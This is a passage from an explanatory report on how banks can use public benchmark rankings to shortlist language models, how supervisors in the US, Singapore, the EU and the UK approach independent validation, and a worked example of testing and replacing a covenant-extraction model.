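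The weights create a problem for specialist work. Between equally rated models, it takes about 15 wins on tests weighted 0.054 to offset one loss on a test weighted 0.8. A rarely reported test of compliance reasoning would barely affect the ranking, even though it could easily be the most relevant public evidence a compliance department has. Coverage and recency measure a test's popularity among developers, who have little reason to report a test of Australian banking rules.

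Counting only wins also ignores their size, so a model that wins by 0.1 points gets the same credit as one that wins by 20. Hudson suggests treating near-ties as draws, but hasn't done so yet because the right margin differs between benchmarks.

### What a banking score consists of

Hudson's appendix lists the benchmarks behind nearly every activity, and some of those used for the banking scores are surprising.

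| Banking domain | Activities behind the score | Number of benchmarks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Banking | Analysing data | 87 |
| Wholesale Trading | Analysing data | The same 87 |
| Regulations and Compliance | Monitoring processes or surroundings; identifying objects and events; checking compliance with standards; using relevant knowledge | 21; 137; 46; 28 |
| Sales | Building relationships; selling; resolving conflicts | 6; 0; 0 |
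| Human Resource Management | Six activities, including staffing and coaching | 0 for all six |

The Trade Banking and Wholesale Trading domains always produce the same ranking because both depend on the same single activity. Four of that activity's 87 benchmarks are about finance, going by their names. Many of the others are maths competitions and school or university exams. Another domain, Product Specific Fulfillment, depends entirely on "Assisting and Caring for Others", whose 21 benchmarks include two versions of a medical test.

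Regulations and Compliance is a bigger worry, since a bank might well rely on it. The four activities count equally, and the benchmarks for the first two, which make up half the score, mostly involve video, images, screens or cybersecurity. LLM Stats gives vision a weight of only 5% in its general ranking. A bank whose compliance staff work with text could therefore get a more relevant ranking from the general leaderboard than from the compliance domain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions an analysis that found Claude models strong at coding but weak at vision and maths. A model with that profile would lose points in the compliance domain even if the bank's compliance work involved no images.

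Many benchmarks also count toward several activities. The 452 benchmarks have 1,750 assignments to activities, or nearly four each, and MMLU, an old exam-style test of general knowledge, counts in at least ten. Domains that look independent therefore share much of their evidence. Some benchmarks also seem to be listed more than once. For example, the validation questions of MMMU, a test that uses pictures, seem to appear under three names, and models whose scores are listed under different names are never compared on them.

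Hudson calls the links a candidate mapping, open to correction, and says they depend on the judgement of whoever maintains them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) also uses O*NET, but maps individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. A language model did the mapping, and two people checked a sample of 90, with agreement of about 90%. A bank could use this method to find the benchmark questions that involve regulations.

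Better mapping can't make up for missing tests, though. Of the 19,179 examples that Wang and colleagues mapped from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, 1.4% involved management and 0.3% legal work. Hudson found no benchmark for 17 of his 41 activities. He keeps those activities in the scheme to show the gaps, and he warns that scores for compliance and finance come from general tests and are weak evidence.

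### How much the rankings differ

Hudson compares a general ranking of models, based on their average across all work activities, with the rankings for four domains: IT Management, Customer Management, Regulations and Compliance, and Market Operations. He reports that the order varies substantially between domains, and that models with freely downloadable weights are competitive or ahead in several. A bank that shortlisted only the leaders of the general ranking could miss those models.

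Hudson built the general ranking himself from the same scores, so this is only an indirect comparison with a published leaderboard. Some of the differences may also be noise. Half of the Customer Management score comes from the six benchmarks for building relationships, and most models probably have results on only a few of those. When a domain's ranking rests on so few results, it will differ from the general ranking even if no model is especially good in that domain. He could test for this by splitting each domain's benchmarks in half and checking whether the same models stand out in both halves.

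Other research suggests that real differences between domains are fairly small. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve public benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid work. A single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The work benchmarks, including one about banking, didn't form a separate group.

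But when Zhu predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of about 1. One factor did better with a different family of prediction methods, so this is modest evidence for separate abilities. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which most subject rankings are close to the general ranking but a smaller set differ substantially.

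In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the shared factor. Newer models do better on nearly everything, so a bank would get much of the benefit by shortlisting recent models from leading developers, without any calculation. Hudson's method is worth running only if it does better than that simple rule.

### Scores that developers choose to report

Hudson says that his data mix developers' own results with independent ones and that he verified neither. But LLM Stats' *How we measure AI* (2026) says the site reruns benchmarks itself and labels the results it hasn't verified. On six popular tests, it had verified between 71% and 95% of the entries. Both accounts can be true if Hudson's software takes all the scores and ignores the labels. A bank could use only verified scores, but it would probably lose more of the specialist tests, which already have too few results.

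Exaggerated scores may not be the main problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the published scores of eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own reruns. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. The models ranked in the same order on both sets of scores, so a method that counts only wins would have given the same result with either set. The comparison covers only one well-known benchmark and one model per developer, and inflation could be worse on tests that nobody reruns.

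Missing scores are more troubling because Hudson's method ignores a benchmark if a model has no score on it. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and its model beats a rival on six. If the developer publishes only those six, the method gives its model a perfect record against that rival. *Model dating game* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) counts more than 150 scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5.4, and notes that each company's releases feature a handpicked mix of benchmarks. A bank can reduce the problem by comparing two models only on tests that an independent evaluator has run on both.

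### No check against a bank's own results

Hudson compared four ways of weighting the benchmarks and found that the rankings hardly change. The rank correlation between any two versions, averaged over four domains, is above 0.90. The elaborate weights therefore add little to a version that treats all benchmarks equally. However, the top two models in IT Management swap places if the weight uses discrimination alone, so a bank that buys the top-ranked model would buy a different one.

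His other checks cover the factors in the weight, the gap between domain and general rankings, and the number of scores available for each domain. All four checks use the same public data. None compares the rankings with an internal test at Commonwealth Bank or anywhere else, so nobody outside the bank knows whether the top models for Regulations and Compliance do better on its compliance work.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment, has public and private test collections. Five models finished in almost the same order on both, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00, where 0.90 means two adjacent models swapped places. However, both collections cover the same six skills, so they resemble each other more than a public exam resembles a test built from a bank's files.

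*Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026), by contrast, reports that rankings on public datasets did not carry over to data from businesses. The models tested make predictions from tables, as a credit-scoring model does, and aren't language models. Still, the study shows that public rankings can mislead a buyer when developers tune their models to public tests and the buyer's data look different.

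Commonwealth Bank could settle much of this by publishing the correlation between its internal test results and the domain scores for ten models it has already tested. With only ten models, the rank correlation would need to be about 0.65 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### A shortlist first, then the bank's own test

Hudson presents the method as a way to screen models, and leaves the choice to an evaluation written for the particular use. The scores also can't replace reviews of privacy, security and legal terms. They are relative, so a score of 60 means that a model is one standard deviation above the average model in the data. That score doesn't show whether the model finds 99% of covenants. A domain score is an average, so it can also hide a failure. For example, a model that scores 70 for judging quality and 30 for checking compliance gets 50 for Loans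 and Deposits.

The bank still has to decide how far down the ranking to look. Suppose its own test has a correlation of 0.79 with the public domain score, as two public benchmarks had on average in Zhu's data, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves. The chance that the model with the higher public score also does better on the bank's test depends on its lead. The last column assumes that the bank's task is less like the public tests:

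| Lead in public score | Chance of winning, correlation 0.79 | Chance of winning, correlation 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 57% | 53% |
| 10 points | 82% | 66% |
| 20 points | 97% | 79% |

A two-point lead is almost no reason to prefer a model, and Hudson says that established models' scores typically move by up to two points when he updates the data. A 20-point lead is a good reason to skip the weaker model if the task resembles public tests. If it doesn't, about one in five models trailing by 20 points would have won, so the shortlist should be longer.

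For the covenant task, the bank would first remove models that it can't use because of their price, speed or hosting. It would then compare the rest on scores for the relevant activities, such as getting information and checking compliance, instead of relying on one domain average. That might leave six models within ten points of the leader. Hudson's method doesn't consider price, so the bank might add a cheap model that scored lower. Running the 400 questions on seven models at $0.40 each would cost $1,120, and the bank would use the limits it wrote down earlier to judge which models pass.

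Public scores are also useful after the purchase. Hudson suggests retesting when a newer model's public score leads by more than a set amount. This answers his objection about the pace of releases, since not every launch would need a test. Based on the table, that amount should be closer to ten points than two.

He also uses the scores to pick a fallback from a different supplier in case the first one has an outage or changes its terms. About half of the firms that Mousavizadeh and Ayles track use more than one technology partner in their publicly announced AI projects, so many already have a candidate. The bank should run its own test on the fallback in advance, because there will be no time during an outage.

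The bank can check its screening by occasionally testing one or two models that the public scores would have ruled out. If those keep failing, it can shorten the list of models it tests. If one of them wins, the bank has found a task for which public scores are a poor guide.

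## Supervisors and independent validation

In most of these cases, the people who built or chose a system also wrote its test. They know the task best, but they also want the system to pass, so bank supervisors prefer that someone else check it. In this check, which banks call validation, people independent of the builders decide whether the system is fit for its intended use.

In the US, the idea of independent validation comes mainly from April 2011 guidance by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter. It dealt with statistical models, such as those that price loans or estimate losses. Its main principle was "effective challenge", which means that informed people with no stake in a model look for its weaknesses and can get it changed. That takes incentives,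 competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on the model's launch, lacks competence if they have never read a loan agreement, and lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore them.

Under SR 11-7, validation included examining a model's design, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Testing a model on the imaginary bank's 400 held-out covenant questions is part of the third task. It doesn't show whether a language model was a sensible choice for the work, or whether five questions per loan cover everything the credit department needs to know.

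### US guidance that leaves out language models

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), at the OCC. With the bulletin, the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and its handbook on model risk management.

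The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank may need it if it has many models or complex ones. It still covers testing, validation, monitoring and products from outside suppliers. But it sets no enforceable standard, and the OCC tells banks that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner could presumably still criticise a bank whose weak controls had led to losses, but would need grounds other than non-compliance with the guidance.

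The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". That excludes nearly every system in the cases above, including Morgan Stanley's assistant. The guidance addresses banks, so hedge funds such as Bridgewater and Balyasny would be outside it anyway.

The guidance can cover only part of a process. If the covenant extractor passes each borrower's debt limit to a statistical model that estimates the chance of default, the guidance covers the default model but not the extractor. Whoever validates the default model still has good reason to ask where its inputs come from and how often they are wrong, and the bank can answer only with the results of its own test of the extractor.

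The bulletin gives no alternative rules for the systems it excludes. Banks must still obey laws that apply whatever software they use. For example, a US lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give the specific reasons, even if a language model helped with the decision. Such laws don't set a minimum accuracy or number of test questions, so each bank decides how to show that a copilot works.

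In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information collects comments and does not set rules, so guidance would take longer.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Validators can examine the theory behind a credit-scoring formula, but not the workings of a language model whose supplier keeps them secret. Detailed rules could also be out of date within a year. But effective challenge doesn't require knowing how a model works. An independent credit officer can still check whether the extractor found the right clause, and the agencies could have recommended at least that check. Many large banks will probably do it anyway, since they already employ validators.

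### Singapore's guidelines and their two start dates

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has been more direct. In 2024 it published an information paper on good practice in banks' use of AI. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists independent validation or peer review before deployment among the practices, with the choice depending on the risk. A summary on the legal site Mondaq includes "selection, testing and evaluation of generative AI models in the bank's use cases", which nearly describes a custom evaluation.

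MAS then turned these practices into guidelines for the whole sector, including insurers and asset managers. They cover all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 13, 2025 | MAS publishes a draft for comment |
| March 20, 2026 | MAS publishes a toolkit to help firms apply the draft |
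| October 7, 2026 | MAS issues the final guidelines |
| October 7, 2027 | Expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect |
| October 7, 2028 | Expectations on life cycle controls and capabilities take effect |

The October 2028 deadline probably matters more for testing than the 2027 start date that most news reports give. MAS's statement on the draft, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), lists evaluation and testing, monitoring, and change management under "key AI life cycle controls". If the final version keeps that arrangement, firms have until October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing and on changes of model. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, confirms that firms may work in phases, with Sections 3 and 4 of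 the guidelines first and Sections 5 and 6 a year later.

The order makes some sense, because a firm has to know which AI systems it uses, and how much harm each could do, before it can decide how thoroughly to test them. But a firm that waits until 2028 to write its first golden set will be running untested systems for two years, which is a long time in this field.

MAS guidelines are not law either. But unlike the US agencies, MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, so ignoring them can worsen that assessment.

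The industry objected mainly to the draft's scope. ASIFMA (2026), an association of banks and securities firms in Asia, called the draft "overly broad" because it might require full governance for low-impact internal tools, such as one that flags anomalies. MAS kept the broad scope but expects firms to match their efforts to the risk. As Tan reports, each firm should work out how best to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use. The drawback is that a firm has to choose its own pass mark and be able to defend it. Writing down the cost of each kind of error, as the imaginary bank did when it compared models A and B, would be a good start.

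CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are responsible for AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or runs it. An insurer in Singapore that used BlackRock's Aladdin Copilot to deliver a service would therefore want to see BlackRock's unpublished test results or run its own test.

The toolkit, which MAS worked on with a consortium that included 24 banks, insurers and capital market firms, gives more practical help. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, its handbook has four parts, on oversight, risk management, the AI life cycle, and the staff and infrastructure a firm needs. It comes with case studies from member firms. The consortium wrote the handbook to match the draft, so firms should check its advice against the final text.

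Four days after the toolkit came out, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, based on its members' experience with over 30 uses. One of its two detailed case studies is about extracting and summarising information from documents, which is the covenant task. A spreadsheet lists each guardrail and the stage at which a bank should apply it. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

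### The EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act has a binding rule on testing, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. This is also why the imaginary bank wrote down its limits before it ran any model. In banking, the rule mainly affects systems that judge whether an individual is creditworthy.

The EU has postponed the start date for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, report. Many older guides give the earlier date. The covenant extractor would probably not count as high-risk, because it reads existing loans to companies and doesn't decide whether a person can borrow.

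The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has decided against rules specifically for AI. On October 19, 2026, it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a page of good and poor practice based on its supervisory work and trials with firms. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, expects closer scrutiny of firms' AI and advises them to have evidence ready. In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A dated test set, with limits and results, is the kind of evidence a UK firm could show a supervisor, even though no AI-specific rule requires one.

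### What validation adds to a developer's test

Supervisors mostly leave the method of validation to firms. In a July 2026 paper, Payzun and colleagues propose a method based on five pillars. It is a position paper with no experiment, so it can't show that systems validated this way fail less often. Prometeia also works on validating AI for financial institutions and stands to gain from a broad definition of that work. The method is still useful as a list of things a developer's test can miss.

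Applied to the covenant extractor, the pillars raise questions like these:

| Pillar | Questions for the validators |
|---|---|
| Data | Do the 100 test agreements resemble the thousands in the bank's files, including old scans? |
| Model design | Does the job need such an expensive model? Did the team write down its assumptions? |
| Performance | How often is the system wrong, on which agreements, and how badly? |
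| Use and governance | Who checks a doubtful answer? Who has to approve a change? |
| IT architecture and implementation | What happens if 200 analysts use the system at once, or the supplier's service fails? |

The 400 held-out questions test performance but provide little evidence about the other pillars, and a good score on one pillar doesn't make up for a bad result on another. For example, no golden set would reveal that a 95% accurate extractor stops working at the end of each quarter, when every analyst needs it. The validators therefore produce a package of evidence instead of a single score, and use it to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it.

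A second difference is the kind of evidence. A developer's test often looks only at the final answer. BlackRock's tests also compare the copilot's steps with the expected ones, and Payzun and colleagues want validators to look at three levels of detail. Suppose a later version of the extractor searches the bank's files for amendments and writes the debt limit into the monitoring system itself:

- The output shows whether the limit is right.
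- Partial evidence, such as a list of the documents the system opened, shows whether it had the latest amendment.
- The full trace shows every search, every retry and every record it changed.

An agent might write the limit to the wrong borrower's record, notice the mistake, and then write it to the right one. The output would look correct, but the first borrower's record would still be wrong, and only the full trace or a complaint months later would show it. The more power an agent has to change real systems, the more validators need to see the trace. They need it much less for an extractor that only answers questions on a screen.

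Validators can also rerun failed questions to find the cause. Model A got 20 of the 400 questions wrong. The validators could give it those 20 again with only the relevant clause and its amendments instead of the whole agreement. If it now gets 13 right, it probably failed on those because it couldn't find the clause in a long document, and the team could try splitting agreements into parts. The other seven look like reading mistakes, which call for better instructions or a different model. Developers could run the same test, but they have little reason to once their system has passed.

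Averages are another weak point. Payzun and colleagues recommend reporting results by category, along with the worst failures. Suppose 12 of the 80 held-out agreements have amendments:

| Agreements | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without amendments | 340 | 330 | 97% |
| With amendments | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| All | 400 | 380 | 95% |

The system passes overall, but it gets one question in six wrong on amended loans. These loans may well matter most, because borrowers in difficulty often ask to change their terms. The 83% accuracy on amended loans comes from only 12 agreements, so its margin of error is at least 9 percentage points. A validator could reasonably approve the system for unamended loans and ask for more test cases before approving it for amended ones.

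All this takes time and money, and a tool that tidies up internal meeting notes doesn't need it. Payzun and colleagues agree that the requirements depend on the use. The peer review that MAS mentioned in 2024 would be enough for many small tools. In such a review, somebody from another team reads the test, tries some awkward inputs and signs the result.

### Replacing a model

Suppose the supplier of model A gives 90 days' notice that it will withdraw the model, and offers a cheaper, faster successor. The prompt and the documents stay the same. Payzun and colleagues argue that the switch can still undo the earlier validation, because a model with better average accuracy may refuse different requests, cite sources differently or be more sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

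They advise rerunning three groups of cases: answers that the bank has already accepted, known failures, and high-risk scenarios. The imaginary bank keeps 150 such questions in its regression suite. Twenty are high-risk, such as agreements where an amendment adds a covenant, and the new model has to get all of those right. The suite costs $45 to run at the new price of $0.30 a question, so the team runs it first. It then runs both models on the held-out set with the original limits:

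| Check | Limit | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk cases in the regression suite | All 20 right | 20 | 20 |
| Accurate answers | At least 380 of 400 | 380 | 386 |
| Missed covenants | At most 3 of 300 | 3 | 6 |
| Format faults | At most 20 of 400 | 9 | 17 |
| Cost per agreement | At most $2 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Time for 95% of answers | At most 30 seconds | 28 seconds | 19 seconds |

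The new model is more accurate, cheaper and faster, but it can't be released because of the covenants it misses. If a missed covenant costs $600 and any other error costs $10, as estimated earlier, the new model's expected error cost is $9.50 per question, compared with about $5.30 for the old model.

The team might reasonably object that this is bad luck. Suppose both models missed the same two covenants, the old model missed one more, and the new model missed four more. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 38% of the time. But the bank can block the release without proof that the new model is worse, because it needs evidence that the model is good enough and doesn't have it yet.

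The validators rerun the six missed cases, giving the new model only the relevant clauses, and it gets five right. In all five, the covenant was in an amendment near the end of the file. The team adds an instruction to read every amendment before answering "none" and tries it on development agreements.

The final test needs new agreements because the team has now studied some of the 400 questions. The validators choose 40 agreements with 200 questions, 150 of them about covenants that exist. Two credit officers need 67 hours in total to answer the questions, which costs about $4,000. The new model gets 191 right and misses one covenant, so it passes.

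One miss in 150 is weak evidence, though, because the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The validators therefore approve the model on the condition that a credit officer checks every "none" answer for three months, at an average cost of about $0.50 per question. If the bank processes 1,000 agreements in that time, the officers will check around 1,250 of these answers and learn far more about the miss rate than they could from a test of this size.

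The bank can also release the model in stages. In shadow mode, the new model processes live agreements in the background while staff see only the old model's answers, and an officer reads the cases where the two disagree. This finds new mistakes with little review work, but misses those that both models make. After that, one lending team can use the new model before the rest do. These stages are possible only if approval is fast enough. An eight-week wait for sign-off, as BlackRock used to have, would take up most of the 90 days.

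The record of the change should include:

- the exact versions of the model, prompt and test sets, and the reason for the change
- the results of every run, including the one that failed
- the six missed covenants, their cause and the fix
- the name of the person who approved the release, the condition and its end date
- a plan in case the new model has to be switched off after the old one has gone

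The failed run matters because an inadequate model can pass by chance if it is tested often enough. A model that misses 2% of covenants has about a 20% chance of passing a test that allows one miss in 150, and about a 48% chance of passing at least one of three such tests. A supervisor who saw only the final result would not know how many attempts came before it.

The bank also needs a log of live answers so that it can trace a later complaint to its cause. Payzun and colleagues recommend logging the model version, the prompt, the documents used, response times, errors and any tool calls. Loan agreements are confidential, so the log should refer to a document instead of copying its text.

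Payzun and colleagues also want tests after changes to search, tools, guardrails and software libraries, but a small change may need only the regression suite rather than the full process.

Sometimes a supplier changes a model without the bank noticing. Using a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter reduces this risk. The bank can also send the system the same 50 questions every morning, for $15 a day, using questions it has always got right. If a change makes the system fail 5% of such questions, there is a 92% chance that it will fail at least one of the 50 on the first day. Models occasionally get a question wrong that they normally get right, so the bank should repeat any failed question a few times before it calls the supplier.
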